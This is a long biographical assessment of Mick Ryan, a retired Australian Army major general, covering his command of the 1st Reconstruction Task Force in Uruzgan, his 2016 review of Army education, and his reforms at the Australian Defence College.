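# Mick Ryan: Australian Army Officer and Writer on Future War

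## Who is Mick Ryan, and what did he do on operations?

Mick Ryan is a retired major general of the Australian Army who writes about strategy, the war in Ukraine and the military use of new technology. He graduated from the Royal Military College, Duntroon, in Canberra in 1989, joined the Army's engineers, and retired in 2022 after four years in charge of the Australian Defence College. He is now a fellow at the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, and the author of several books on war.

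Ryan's standing as a commentator comes from both his commands and his writing. He led soldiers at five levels, from a troop up to a brigade, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point that made him an adjunct scholar. While still in uniform, he also wrote about robotics, artificial intelligence and how armies adapt. How well this equips him to judge future wars depends partly on what he did in past ones, and the published record of that is uneven. Most of the dates below come from a biography on The Cove, the Army's own professional-development website. The biography is good evidence of which posts he held, but weak on what he achieved in them.

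A combat engineer clears mines and bombs, demolishes obstacles, builds bridges and supplies water so that other troops can move and live in the field. A lieutenant colonel commands a battalion or regiment of several hundred soldiers. A brigadier commands a brigade, which has several battalions or regiments and several thousand soldiers. A major general commands a division of several brigades, or runs a large institution such as the Defence College.

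| Dates | Appointment |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Graduated from Duntroon as a combat engineer |
| 2000 | East Timor, with the 6RAR Battalion Group |
| 2003 | Lead planner of the Australian Defence Force's first roadmap for network-centric warfare (linking sensors, commanders and weapons by data network) |
| 2005 | Deputy J3 (operations), Multi-National Security Transition Command – Iraq, Baghdad |
| 2006–2007 | Commander, 1st Combat Engineer Regiment |
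| August 2006 – April 2007 | Commander, 1st Reconstruction Task Force, Afghanistan |
| 2008 | Army Headquarters, working on the Adaptive Army reforms |
| 2009 | Military Assistant to the Chief of Army |
| 2010–2011 | Pakistan Afghanistan Coordination Cell, US Joint Staff, Washington |
| From January 2013 | Director General Strategic Plans, Army Headquarters |
| October 2014 – February 2016 | Commander, 1st Brigade, Darwin |
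| February 2016 – October 2017 | Director General Training and Doctrine; author of the Ryan Review of Army education |
| January 2018 – 2022 | Commander, Australian Defence College |

He spent much of the time between these posts studying. He learned Indonesian at the Defence Force School of Languages and took a bachelor's degree in Asian Studies at the University of New England. He then attended two US Marine Corps schools, the Command and Staff College, where he was a distinguished graduate, and the School of Advanced Warfighting. In 2012 he completed a master's degree in international public policy, with distinction, at Johns Hopkins University.

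### East Timor and Baghdad

Ryan served in East Timor in 2000, when the United Nations was administering the territory after its vote to leave Indonesia. He was part of a group built around an infantry unit, the 6th Battalion, Royal Australian Regiment. His Indonesian may well have been useful there. The Army's biography covers the deployment in one line and doesn't describe his duties.

In 2005 Ryan served in Baghdad as deputy J3, the deputy head of the operations branch, in the American-led headquarters that trained Iraqi forces. His time there is only a little better documented. The author's note to an article he later wrote for an American military journal confirms the post but adds no detail. The headquarters was preparing local forces to take over from foreign ones, and his next deployment had the same purpose on a far smaller scale.

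### The 1st Reconstruction Task Force

Ryan wrote at length about Afghanistan, and other people left accounts of the same place. In May 2006 the Australian government announced that it would send a Reconstruction Task Force, a unit of engineers and protecting troops, to Uruzgan, a mostly Pashtun province in the south where Dutch forces had the lead. Ryan commanded the first rotation from the provincial capital, Tarin Kowt. The Cove dates his command from August 2006. The unit seems to have arrived in September, the month given in both the Nautilus Institute's *Mentoring Task Force*, a research file on the deployment, and *Rebuilding Afghanistan One Mud Brick at a Time*, the memoir of an engineer who went ahead to reconnoitre for it.

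*The Other Side of the COIN* (Ryan, 2007) is Ryan's fullest account of his unit's work. COIN is the military abbreviation for counterinsurgency, a campaign against an armed movement that depends on winning or controlling the local population. The web version names no author, but "Lieutenant Colonel Mick Ryan" appears at the head of the article's pages in the printed *Australian Army Journal* (2007). He signed a shorter version in the Royal Australian Engineers' corps magazine, *Australian Sapper* (2007), and a more general one in the American journal *Parameters*, which the US Army reprinted as *The Military and Reconstruction Operations* (Ryan, 2010). In all three, Ryan is assessing the work of a unit he commanded.

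Ryan argued that the side that wins the population's support wins the war, so killing insurgents could only be part of the job. Villagers also needed a reason to stop helping the Taliban. Rebuilding might give them one, but most aid agencies could not work safely in southern Afghanistan. Military engineers could, because they were able to defend themselves while they built. The aim was to make the Taliban "irrelevant", as Ryan put it.

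The task force divided its work into top-down and bottom-up projects. Top-down projects followed the priorities of provincial officials and tended to be large and slow. Bottom-up projects followed the wishes of a single village and were small and quick, so people could see results while the large projects were under way. Both kinds included construction and training, because a new clinic is not much use if nobody can staff or repair it. The task force renovated buildings ranging from the provincial hospital to village mosques, mentored officials in the reconstruction ministry and the mayor's office, and trained young men in basic trades.

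The unit that did this was unusual by Army standards. One battalion headquarters, with its own intelligence staff and a small section of civil engineers and surveyors, commanded a company of engineers, a company of infantry, a cavalry platoon and a logistics company. Ryan had a large budget approved before departure and staff with the authority to spend it, so he did not have to refer each contract to Australia. The Nautilus Institute puts the government's allocation for the task force at A$218.2 million over three financial years. The buildings accounted for little of that. Officers of the second rotation, who finished much of what Ryan's had begun, listed about US$700,000 for the hospital and US$400,000 for a headquarters for the National Directorate of Security, the Afghan intelligence service. Most of the money presumably went on getting several hundred soldiers to Uruzgan and keeping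 them safe there.

The village package best illustrates how the parts fitted together. It began with what Ryan calls a "human map" of the province, a running record of the important people and their relationships. Staff updated it from soldiers' conversations on worksites, other units' patrol reports and earlier engineer reconnaissance. The map helped planners choose a village where a project would reach the right people and draw support away from the Taliban. They planned the construction first and then arranged security to suit it, picking engineers from one company and guards from another.

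Army engineers would ordinarily visit a site, measure it, return to base to prepare, and come back later to build. Ryan thought this sequence was efficient but self-defeating in Uruzgan, because villagers had heard many promises from passing armies and a departing convoy looked like another one. His engineers therefore arrived with water tanks, tank stands and prefabricated kits for renovating a mosque already on their trucks. They consulted the *malik*, the village head, and started work at once. The soldiers called these jobs "backyard blitzes" after an Australian television programme in which builders made over a garden within hours.

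In an article quoted by the Nautilus Institute, a journalist from *The Age* reported in February 2007 that people in four villages had asked for their mosques to be repaired and offered to protect the soldiers from the Taliban during the work. Mosque kits also answered Taliban claims that foreigners were hostile to Islam. But loading a kit in advance decides much of what a village will get before anyone has asked the malik.

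The teaching was partly improvised, and Ryan admits that the Army had underrated trade training before the deployment. The school in Tarin Kowt ran month-long courses, paid trainees a wage, and gave graduates a Pashto-language certificate, a tool kit and some help finding work. Later in the tour, every course had at least one Afghan instructor who had graduated from the school, which Ryan intended as preparation for the Australians' departure. The school outlasted his command by some years. According to a Defence release of March 2010, carried by Scoop as *A Difference Made*, Australian soldiers were still running it and preparing to expand it, so after four years it had evidently not passed to Afghan control. Ryan's articles contain no figures for how many graduates found or kept jobs.

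Nobody had planned to train Afghan army engineers, but when the chance came, Ryan's staff set up a monthly cycle in which the Afghans had a week of formal instruction, two weeks on operations with the task force and a week of leave. Their American trainers joined them on operations. Villagers then saw Afghan soldiers putting up a water tank, which Ryan believed did more for the Afghan government's reputation than Australians doing the same job. The mission later shifted toward mentoring, and the unit became a Mentoring and Reconstruction Task Force in October 2008 and a Mentoring Task Force in February 2010.

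In the 2007 article, Ryan describes the tour as an "adaptation battle", in which the Taliban watched the coalition for patterns while the task force tried to learn faster and disguise its habits. His staff reviewed each operation afterwards, held weekly training on the lessons, and posted their documents on a web page for later rotations. He credits the government scientist Anne-Marie Grisogono, who studied complex adaptive systems, as a significant influence. Adaptation, meaning changes in tactics, equipment, organisation or strategy in response to what a force learns in war, has been his main subject ever since.

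### Did the work weaken the Taliban?

Ryan claims that the task force did what it promised and that such work shifts popular sympathy away from insurgents. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. He cites goodwill in the villages, constant requests for places at the trade school and, in a footnote, the absence of attacks on task force projects during the tour. The lack of attacks is the most concrete of these, but it could have other explanations. Ryan describes the Taliban as less active in Uruzgan than in some other parts of the south, and his convoys were heavily armed. Early in the third rotation, which began in October 2007, one Australian soldier had died and another had been seriously injured.

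Ryan offers no survey of opinion, before or after, and it is unclear whether anyone in Canberra wanted one. When a senator asked in early 2007 which benchmarks the government was using to judge success in Uruzgan, the foreign affairs department pointed to the Afghanistan Compact, an international agreement about the whole country. In *Parameters*, Ryan calls for measuring legitimacy, local capacity and sustainability using both numbers and judgement, but he reports no such measurements from his own command.

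An engineer who served in Ryan's task force in 2006 returned with the fourth rotation in 2008 and described the changes in Grounded Curiosity's *Lesson Report*. The engineer recalls that Tarin Kowt in 2006 had about 20 cars, a nearly deserted bazaar some 50 metres long, and children who threw rocks at patrols. By 2008 there were hundreds of cars, the bazaar was 200 metres long, and more than 300 new family compounds stood beside the base. The engineer saw five women in the street during seven months on the first tour, and six walking without male relatives on the first patrol of the second.

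The engineer is not a disinterested witness, but there is no particular reason to doubt the length of the bazaar. Residents were spending their own money on brick and concrete houses, which the engineer partly credits to building skills the task force had taught. Other things had changed too. Trucks could use the road to Kandahar at least some of the time, and mobile phone towers had gone up in 2007. The engineer also thought the effectiveness of the new police, soldiers and officials "dubious". A colleague seeing the same streets for the first time was struck by how bad the town was.

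Ryan's account of keeping promises has outside support. In 2010, local people told The Liaison Office, an Afghan research organisation, that the Australians were the best of the foreign forces at delivering what they promised and at monitoring their projects. An Australian Senate inquiry quoted this feedback in its report. The feedback concerns later rotations as well as Ryan's, but "promise only what can be delivered" had been his unit's rule from the start. The inquiry also recorded reservations, in several independent reports and from some witnesses, about the overall effectiveness of Australian aid in the province.

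Researchers who asked about security rather than workmanship reached much bleaker conclusions. *Winning Hearts and Minds in Uruzgan Province*, a study by Tufts University's Feinstein International Center, found that corruption, tribal politics and the heavy-handed conduct of international forces had neutralised any good the aid projects might have done. Respondents blamed insecurity largely on bad government. They described strongmen who had won official posts through their tribal networks and then used those posts to drive out rivals, sometimes by denouncing them to foreign troops as Taliban. In a 2009 Tufts Journal interview, a researcher just back from the province similarly reported that a striking number of Afghans there thought their own government was fuelling the conflict more than the Taliban was.

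This bears on the top-down half of Ryan's model, which took its priorities from provincial officials. He knew the danger, and his 2007 article notes that one tribe, the Populzai, held the governorship and senior security posts and that other tribes resented it. He required contractors to draw 70 per cent of their labour from local people and locked some of them out of worksites when they fell short. That rule spread wages around, but it did not determine who won the contracts or who gained standing from new buildings, and his articles have no breakdown of projects by tribe. If the Tufts respondents were right about the officials, a well-built project could still strengthen the people who were driving their neighbours towards the insurgency. The study did find some short-term benefit in the contact and information that projects gave foreign soldiers, which fits Ryan's account of how his troops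 gathered intelligence.

The political scientist Renard Sexton found that American military aid in Afghanistan reduced violence in districts the coalition already controlled but increased it in contested ones, according to Roll Call's *Did U.S. Aid ‘Win Hearts and Minds’ in Afghanistan?* (2017). Tarin Kowt in 2006 is hard to place in either group. The Australians had a large base two kilometres away, yet the returning engineer remembered Taliban flags on the edge of town and a man who fired rockets into the base for three months. Sexton's finding does not refute Ryan, whose money and methods were different, but it suggests that the order of securing an area and building in it matters, and that construction may help to hold an area without helping to win it.

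Accounts of the province in 2012 were mixed. In *Afghanistan Redux*, Green (2013) describes returning that year as a US Navy reservist and finding a feeling of stability where there had been open war. A 2012 report on the province, in a summary reposted by Defensieweblog (2012), found that people were slowly gaining access to health care and schooling, but that Uruzgan stood "at a crossroads" as foreign troops prepared to leave. In August 2021 the Taliban took Tarin Kowt along with the rest of the country. One task force's eight-month tour can hardly be blamed for that, fourteen years and many decisions later, but neither its projects nor the much larger effort around them made the Taliban irrelevant. A fair conclusion is that Ryan's command built and taught useful things and mostly kept its word, but nobody has shown that it reduced support for the Taliban.

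### The Order of Australia and Washington

Ryan received official recognition within a year of his return. The Commonwealth of Australia Gazette's *Order of Australia* (2008), dated 26 January, lists Lieutenant Colonel Michael Barry Ryan as a Member of the Order in the Military Division, for "exceptional performance of duties" in command of the task force. This public record is firmer evidence than any biography, but the award was for his conduct as a commander, not the task force's effect on Uruzgan.

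From 2010 to 2011, Ryan worked at the Pentagon in the Pakistan Afghanistan Coordination Cell of the US Joint Staff, which supports America's most senior military officer. He first headed the cell's division for governance, development and engagement, then moved to a new strategy and policy division. Connolly, an Australian who commanded a later task force, also worked in the cell, according to the author's note in his paper *Counterinsurgency in Uruzgan 2009*.

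According to the Army's biography, Ryan led the cell's support to General John Allen during Allen's Senate confirmation for the command in Afghanistan. He also led the Joint Staff's effort for the President's 2010 annual review of policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan. That would have put him close to the central debate about the war, while the White House was deciding whether its troop surge was working. But leading such an effort can mean anything from writing the military's assessment to compiling other people's contributions, and the biography doesn't give enough detail to tell which he did.

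## What did he try to change in the Army?

Between deployments, Ryan worked on the Army's organisation, planning and teaching. He held planning and staff posts, commanded a brigade, and then led the 2016 study of Army education that carries his name. Headquarters work is collective and mostly anonymous, so it is hard to tell how much he contributed to the earlier reforms. His contribution to the study is easier to judge because he signed it and the Army published it.

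### Networks and the Adaptive Army

Ryan later described the Army that went to East Timor in 1999 as an industrial-age organisation with an immature approach to networking. Over the next few years Australian planners took up the American theory of network-centric warfare. According to Ryan's *After Afghanistan* (2014), the service chiefs endorsed the first Australian roadmap for it in November 2003, and new editions came out in 2005, 2007 and 2009.

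According to his biography on The Cove, Ryan was lead planner of the first roadmap. His own article covers the roadmaps but doesn't mention that he worked on them. By 2014 the phrase had gone out of use, but Ryan still thought that links between sensors, commanders and weapons had been a defining feature of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He warned that opponents with cheap sensors, drones and jamming equipment could disrupt those links, and that the Army might not have the better network next time.

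The Adaptive Army reorganisation of 2008 was meant to pass lessons faster from units in the field to units about to deploy, because the Army had been on operations continuously since 1999. It abolished Land Command and Training Command and created a single Forces Command in 2009. Ryan called it the Army's largest reorganisation since 1971. Its designers gave the headquarters "learning loops" of three lengths: short for the 1st Division's headquarters and Special Operations Command, medium for Forces Command, and long for Army Headquarters. Each was to have a board that collected lessons and shared them with the others.

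According to the biography, Ryan spent most of 2008 on this reform and became military assistant to the Chief of Army in 2009. A military assistant sees a great deal from the chief's office but has little authority. The biography does not show which parts of the design were Ryan's.

Eight years later he had to assess the results. Ryan (2016), in *The Ryan Review*, credits Adaptive Army with better training of whole units against clearer standards. But each command still ran its own lessons process, only loosely linked to the others, and some people told his team that the training of individual soldiers had declined. Sharing lessons was a large part of the reform's purpose, and it had worked least well. Ryan deserves credit for reporting this about a reform he had worked on.

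### A small army after Afghanistan

In January 2013 Ryan became Director General Strategic Plans at Army Headquarters. He was responsible for the Army's future structure, its experiments and its contribution to the Defence White Paper, the government's periodic statement of defence policy. The biography does not specify whether he worked on the 2013 or the 2016 White Paper. He also oversaw the Army's journal and set up the Land Power Forum, a website for professional debate. In 2014 he co-wrote *The Fundamentals of Land Power*, the Army's senior work of doctrine, the official guidance on how it fights and operates.

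Ryan made his fullest argument from this period in *After Afghanistan*, published in the journal *Security Challenges* in 2014. He thought the Army had been good at collecting tactical lessons from its recent wars but had given much less attention to lessons about itself as an institution. He said openly that one use of these institutional lessons would be to give the Army's leaders room to manoeuvre in debates over policy and budgets.

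Much of his case was about warning time. From the 1970s to the 1990s, Australian planners assumed that they could keep a small army and expand it when a serious threat appeared. Ryan argued that this had left a hollow force that only just coped with East Timor, and that governments had since sent troops abroad at much shorter notice than intelligence agencies expected. He also doubted that the Army could expand as it had in the world wars, by giving citizens a rifle and a tin hat. A combat brigade now had more than 3,000 troops and hundreds of vehicles on one digital network, and he thought it arguably more complex than a warship or a fighter aircraft. He concluded that a small army had to be ready to "deploy as is".

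Ryan wanted the Army to have a higher proportion of engineers, intelligence analysts, reconnaissance drones and logistics troops than the mostly infantry force that went to East Timor. He wanted it to keep caring for soldiers with psychological wounds after the deployments ended, since it had let such support lapse after Vietnam. He also argued for placing good staff officers in allied headquarters, where a country that contributes few troops can influence the plan. He had held such jobs in Baghdad and Washington.

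Finally, Ryan argued against people who doubted that Australia needed such an army. The strategist Hugh White had suggested that the army's biggest future task might be defending the continent. Ryan replied that land forces could achieve strategic results far from home, and one of his examples was the deployment to Uruzgan that included his own Reconstruction Task Force. Australia had sent troops there partly to secure a Dutch commitment to southern Afghanistan. That is a fair point about alliances, but he also called Australia's use of land forces in Iraq and Afghanistan "adroit" while conceding that neither war had brought clear strategic success. His doubts about mass mobilisation also look weaker since 2022, when Russia and Ukraine each called up hundreds of thousands of people, although he had allowed that a major war might be an exception.

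### Commanding 1st Brigade

Ryan took command of 1st Brigade in Darwin on 13 October 2014. It was one of the Army's three combat brigades, and the biography calls it the oldest and most operationally experienced. Since 1979 the Army had given its three main formations different specialities, and 1st Brigade's was armoured and mechanised warfare. Once deployments became long and frequent, these differences made it hard for the brigades to take turns at the same job. Under a reform called Plan Beersheba, the Army was giving all three the same mix of units, so 1st Brigade had to share its armour with the other two. Ryan had written that Beersheba was probably only a first step towards an army organised around digital networks.

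US Marines had spent months in Darwin each year since 2012, and the brigade was their obvious local partner. The biography mentions no work with them or any other event from Ryan's sixteen months in command, so it is unclear how the brigade changed under him.

### The Ryan Review

In February 2016 Ryan took charge of the Army's training and doctrine and assembled a small team of regular and reserve members to review the whole field. He signed their report on 21 April. According to a notice on The Cove, the review was commissioned in April, but the team had by then been working for about two months. The report's eight parts cover the history of Army training since Vietnam, the reasons for change, the system as a whole, education, training, doctrine, a proposed future system, and how to put it in place. The team consulted soldiers, officers, instructors and students, then spent days in workshops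 debating what was wrong. Ryan admits that the advice they received varied in quality and was not always based on evidence.

Ryan concluded that the training system was "not broken". Recruits and facilities were good, and the schools had a high priority for staff. But the Army lacked a single strategy joining education, training and doctrine to its expectations of future war. One group of staff wrote personnel policy, another ran courses, and a third forecast the next conflict, with no plan requiring their work to fit together.

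The Army's five-day course for tactics instructors had been inactive because it had no approved requirement, and nobody had reviewed it since 2005. Simulators had cut the annual cost of one tank-driving course from A$2.8 million to A$1.16 million, but the School of Transport's driving simulator had sat unused for more than two years because nobody had funded its upkeep or staff. The schools had apparently delivered less than 80 per cent of the individual training the Army had ordered over three years. For many general skills, this shortfall had no visible effect on the Army's capability, so Ryan suspected that some courses were unnecessary.

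The Army's education was weaker than its training. Professional military education teaches officers and soldiers to reason about war rather than to perform set tasks. Officers typically went about ten years between graduating from Duntroon and attending staff college, and what they studied in between depended on the energy of the local commander. Some units did this well, but Ryan wrote that many found it convenient to be too busy.

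In *Institutional #Learning*, his summary of the findings published in The Strategy Bridge, Ryan blamed an "entitlement culture". The Army taught almost entirely through residential courses, so its people had come to expect courses to teach them whatever they needed to know. He contrasted them with doctors, engineers and lawyers, whose professions expect them to study in their own time. The comparison is a little hard on soldiers because, as he acknowledged, the Army gave them few materials and little career reward for private study.

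Doctrine was the easiest target. The Army had 285 doctrine publications, down from 370, and few people outside the schools read them. They were kept on a restricted network that many reservists could not easily use. The latest standard procedures for a combat brigade ran to 2,422 pages. Ryan had commanded a combat brigade until that February, so he presumably knew what it was like to work with such procedures.

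He also criticized competency-based training, which breaks a job into tasks and tests whether a person can do each one. The Army adopted it in 1997, partly to save money by teaching only what a job required and shortening time at schools. Ryan thought it had helped with trades, since a mechanic can either fit a part or not. But he thought it did not work for the underlying knowledge an officer or sergeant needs over a long career, because nobody can list in advance the problems that person will face. It had not saved much time either, since many schools had split a long course into modules that took about as long in total. The Army's education specialists were also spending much of their time on compliance with civilian accreditation standards when they should have been improving the teaching.

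Ryan's main recommendation was a "human capacity strategy" to bring recruitment, careers, education and training under one plan. He also proposed a professional development framework modelled on civilian professional institutes, which would link promotion to tests of knowledge. A public website would offer readings, discussion guides and short tactical problems for everyone from corporal to general. Doctrine would become shorter, readable and available online, and a single Army Lessons Board would replace the separate meetings left over from Adaptive Army. He suggested considering an Army College and making instructor postings compulsory for officers, as they already were for non-commissioned officers.

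Most of Ryan's recommendations were sensible, and some were not new. In his own history of the subject, he noted that the Army had repeatedly started projects to raise its intellectual level but failed to keep them going. He wanted existing staff to carry out his recommendations as part of their ordinary work, and warned that some of the changes would take a generation.

### What the Army adopted

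The clearest result was *Evolving an Intellectual Edge*, the Australian Army's strategy for professional military education. The Chief of Army endorsed it and ordered its execution through Chief of Army Directive 22-17, which the public cannot read because it is on Defence's protected network. The strategy's goal, mastery of the profession of arms, comes from the Ryan Review, as do the "seven pillars" of that mastery, which range from physical fitness to strategic thinking.

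Its argument starts from Australia's small population. The country can draw its forces from about 8.5 million citizens, far fewer than its larger neighbours. It had made up for this with better technology, but other countries were catching up, and artificial intelligence and robotics were likely to change how armies fight. The Army could not do much about any of this, so it needed an "intellectual edge", an advantage gained by thinking and learning better than an opponent.

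This is a good argument for trying, but it does not show that the attempt will work, since larger neighbours can educate their officers too. The strategy acknowledges that the Army still had to prove that investment in education would produce a more effective fighting force, and it includes no measurement of that effect. It also gives the lead on six of its seven lines of work to the Director General of Training and Doctrine, a post Ryan held until October 2017. The programme therefore depended heavily on one office, which was a risk because its predecessors had tended to lapse.

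Other recommendations produced visible results. The Army created a small directorate for professional military education, which launched The Cove, a public website of articles and study material. The site is probably the most tangible result of the review. The Army also published a biography there that credits Ryan with having "authored and implemented" the review. Neither that biography nor the Army's notice about the strategy mentions a human capacity strategy, a single lessons board or a shorter doctrine library. The Army may have acted on these recommendations without announcing it, but the public record does not fully support the word "implemented".

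Major Sally Graham, an officer at Forces Command headquarters, gave a less positive view in *Redesigning Army's Approach to Learning*, published in Grounded Curiosity after the review. Graham used the review's pillars but thought they described what soldiers should know without explaining how they should think and act. Graham wrote that the schools still favoured assessment over learning and, in a complaint much like Ryan's, competency over changes in behaviour. Professional military education too often took place in the mess on a Thursday or Friday afternoon. The Army had changed somewhat, since Graham also complained that it at times put too much weight on intellect in performance reports.

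### The argument over mission command

Mission command means telling subordinates the aim and letting them choose the method. It lets a junior leader act when a plan fails or a radio stops working, but it requires good judgement from both commanders and subordinates. *Mission Command in the Australian Army* (Glenn, 2017), published in the US Army's journal *Parameters*, compared Australian and American experience of it. Russell Glenn, who had a long professional association with the Australian Army, liked the simplicity of its doctrine but thought its practice fell short. He found that too many leaders lacked the courage to give up control, while too many subordinates stopped listening once they heard that decisions were theirs and didn't check that their actions still fitted the commander's guidance. He also thought the amount of freedom should vary with the situation, because even experienced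 and trusted people sometimes need closer direction.

In *Australian Brig. Ryan*, a 2017 reply for the American defence writer Thomas Ricks, Ryan agreed with almost everything Glenn said, although he had co-written the doctrine that Glenn quoted and was in charge of the training that Glenn criticised. He added that observers at the Army's Combat Training Centre had reported for several years that some commanders could not take the risk of a subordinate failing, though he thought many others could.

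Ryan's explanation was that the Army had neglected education, especially below officer rank. He argued that training prepares people for a mission's task, but they need education to understand its purpose. Without understanding the wider context, they would not see why they needed to check their plans with the headquarters above.

This explains the subordinates in Glenn's account better than it explains the commanders. An officer who will not let a captain make a mistake may understand the purpose but fear the consequences. Graham's explanation fits that case better: exercises rewarded success and discouraged failure, so units rehearsed what they could already do and their leaders had little practice in accepting risk. More reading would not change that unless the Army also changed what it rewarded. Ryan also wanted training to let people fail and learn, but he stressed the education programme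 he was running.

### A second review, ten years on

In 2024 the Chief of Army, Lieutenant General Simon Stuart, commissioned another internal review, this time of the Army as a profession. He reported its findings in May 2026 in an address published by the Australian Army (2026). Stuart considered the Army's purpose, its expertise, and its ability to hold its own members to account. Ryan's study is relevant mainly to the Army's expertise.

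On expertise, Stuart sounded much like Ryan. He thought the system was well designed, but weaknesses in how the Army applied it kept it from reaching its potential. Ryan had worried that the parts did not fit together or take enough account of the future, but Stuart thought the teaching had drifted away from the battlefield, diluted by broad ideas about security and "overly-technocratic" accounts of war. Some of the Ryan Review's vocabulary, such as learning management packages and human capacity, could be called technocratic too. The education strategy that followed the review had called for deeper study of the theory of war, but Stuart's remedies suggest that this had not gone far enough. The Australian Defence Force Academy, where about 40 per cent of Army officers spend three years, will offer its first degree in war studies in 2027.

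They also differed on courses. Ryan wanted less classroom teaching and more study online and in units. Stuart removed what he called arbitrary time limits on initial training, lengthened the recruit course to 13 weeks with more to come, and extended officer training at Duntroon by a third. Their positions don't entirely conflict, because Stuart was dealing with people's first months in uniform and Ryan was more concerned with the years after them. Still, the Army in 2026 was putting time back into residential courses, which Ryan had hoped to make less central.

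Ryan and Stuart differed more sharply over command. Ryan had suggested that for senior officers and non-commissioned officers, who work with other services, departments and allies, influence was becoming more important than the authority to give orders. Stuart made command central again. He wanted commanders to regain powers over discipline and the care of their soldiers, and he made generals accept a written code of honour and conduct before taking up their rank. He did this partly because of the "long shadow" of Afghanistan, after a 2020 inquiry found credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed prisoners and civilians there. At least ten outside bodies now regulated the Army's professional judgement, which Stuart took as a sign of lost trust. Ryan had hardly mentioned this kind of accountability in his key findings in 2016.

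Ryan and Stuart agreed most on adaptation. Stuart made "continual adaptation" the central idea of the Army's transformation and argued that armies now had to adapt in days or weeks. Ryan had been writing about this since Uruzgan, but so had many others, and the war in Ukraine would have led any army chief to emphasise it. Stuart did not credit Ryan in the address.

Stuart also said that reviews of the profession could not be occasional or piecemeal and gave the subject a permanent place in the Army's campaign plan under its senior leaders. This directly addressed the problem of short-lived projects that Ryan had described ten years earlier. *Australian Army chief leaves legacy and an open door for further professionalisation* (2026), published in The Strategist, gave a favourable assessment but left open whether the new training would have its intended effect. Stuart's term ended on 8 July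 2026, seven weeks after the address, leaving his successor, Lieutenant General Susan Coyle, to continue the work.

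## What did he do at the Australian Defence College?

In January 2018 Ryan moved from the Army's schools to the Australian Defence College in Canberra, which educates officers of the Navy, Army and Air Force, along with some civilian officials. The college includes the Australian Defence Force Academy, where cadets study for a University of New South Wales degree, and the staff courses that officers take in mid-career and again before the most senior posts. It also runs training schools, including the School of Languages, where Ryan had learned Indonesian.

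The commander organises the college, manages its contracts with universities and proposes what it teaches. In late 2021 Ryan described his four years there in an interview published as Defence Connect's *Q & A*. He said he had taken his new curriculum to the secretary of the department and the Chief of the Defence Force because it had to meet their requirements. He did not control promotions or most postings, which the services manage themselves, so he couldn't make the services reward officers for what they learned.

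### From three courses to continuous study

In a 2019 interview, republished by Defense.info as *Major General Mick Ryan, Commander Australian Defence College* (2019), Ryan restated the distinction behind his Army review between training, which prepares people for known situations, and education, which helps them when there is no clear answer. For example, drills cannot teach a general whether to advise a minister against using force.

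Officers had previously taken three large courses over a career of about thirty years. Ryan's staff wrote a joint curriculum with five levels, from cadet to general, and the service chiefs endorsed it in 2018. Each level covered strategy and national security, command and ethics, joint warfare, and technology. In 2019 he merged the colleges for mid-career and senior officers to form the Australian War College, and put the training schools under a single centre.

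*The Intellectual Edge* (Ryan, 2020) contains the best argument for continuous study. If an officer attends a course only once a decade, the institution has to predict what that person will need to know for the next ten years. Shorter, more frequent courses make each prediction less risky and let the institution correct it as events change. This partly answers the objection that a forecast used to plan education may be wrong.

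The pandemic then forced much of the teaching online. Ryan had wanted more online study since his 2016 review of Army education, but he concluded that it could never replace meeting in person, because officers also learn by arguing with and supporting one another. He thought the change had exhausted the instructors more than the students.

Chow and Bowers (2021) gave the most useful assessment of these reforms in *Educating for what?*. Both were Australian National University academics who taught at the War College, so they knew it well but were not fully independent of it. They welcomed the new curriculum as a move from "steps" to a "slope", but were less happy with the arrangements for teachers. Military instructors usually stayed for two years and spent the first learning how to teach, and some of the best left after one. Chow and Bowers wanted four-year postings, but many officers saw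 a job at the college as a pause in their careers.

They also found the curriculum too narrow, with whole classes taking the same subjects, and described scepticism and sometimes hostility towards intellectual work in parts of the services. They thought overhauling the services' culture and personnel practices might be the greatest challenge. Ryan had introduced new guides for instructors, but these don't help much if the instructors soon leave. His own experience supports their case for longer postings. He called four years in one job "weird" for an Army officer, but said it had let him get things done.

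### Junior officers and online writing

In Grounded Curiosity's *Reflections on the inaugural DEF Down under*, Ryan credited Clare O'Neill with starting the Australian branch of the Defence Entrepreneurs Forum, an event at which junior members of the military pitch ideas to their seniors. She gathered a team of Army officers in early 2016, after an Australian had attended the original American forum in Chicago. Sixteen people pitched at the first Australian event that December, in a full theatre at the Defence College. Nearly all were from the Army, where Ryan was still in charge of training and doctrine.

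He described himself as an advocate who would connect people pitching ideas to people with money and authority. AIIA Queensland's speaker biography, *Mick Ryan AM (Major General (retired))*, calls him the forum's inaugural president. In December 2017, shortly before he took over the college, he was due to screen the pitches and join the debriefs the day before the forum opened, according to DEF Aus' *#DEFAUS17 Forum Program* (2017). By 2019 the organisers were also inviting Defence's civilian staff to pitch.

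The forum gave junior officers a hearing they would not otherwise have had. The Strategist's *DEFx + NCC* describes a related event at which mostly lieutenants and captains pitched ideas to Ryan and the Deputy Chief of Army, in a format borrowed from the television programme *Shark Tank*. Writing in 2016, within days of the event, Ryan predicted that all of the ideas would have some future in the Army, but there doesn't seem to be a published count of those the services adopted.

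He also encouraged officers to write about their profession online, and did so himself. The Forge's *COMADC Mick Ryan*, a page on Defence's website for military education, lists at least seven of his columns from November 2018 to February 2019. In the 2019 interview he said the reform he was proudest of was the change in attitudes towards intellectual development. Two years later he reported that senior officers had largely ignored the blogs and the forum, and that mid-level leaders often discouraged people from taking part, sometimes because they thought the writers were showing off. Attitudes had evidently changed more among junior officers than among their supervisors.

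### Science fiction and technology courses

In 2018 Ryan set up an elective called the Perry Group, in which selected students used military history and science fiction to imagine the Australian military of 2040. He ran it with the historian Mike Evans and named it after a character in John Scalzi's novels. In The Forge's *Science Fiction, JPME and the Australian Defence College*, Ryan argued that fiction could stop planners from replacing old equipment with newer versions of the same thing, and could help them think through worst cases in advance. He added that fiction should be only one part of an officer's education.

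Fiction can help planners find possibilities they have missed, but they can't use it to decide which ones to spend money on, because a novelist can make an unlikely war feel inevitable. The college also held a science fiction writing competition on the future of learning. *An Eye For A Storm* (Singer and Cole, 2021), a story written for the Australian Defence Force, imagined military education in the 2030s. The Forge's menu lists Perry Group papers only for 2020 and 2021, so the elective may not have outlasted Ryan's command.

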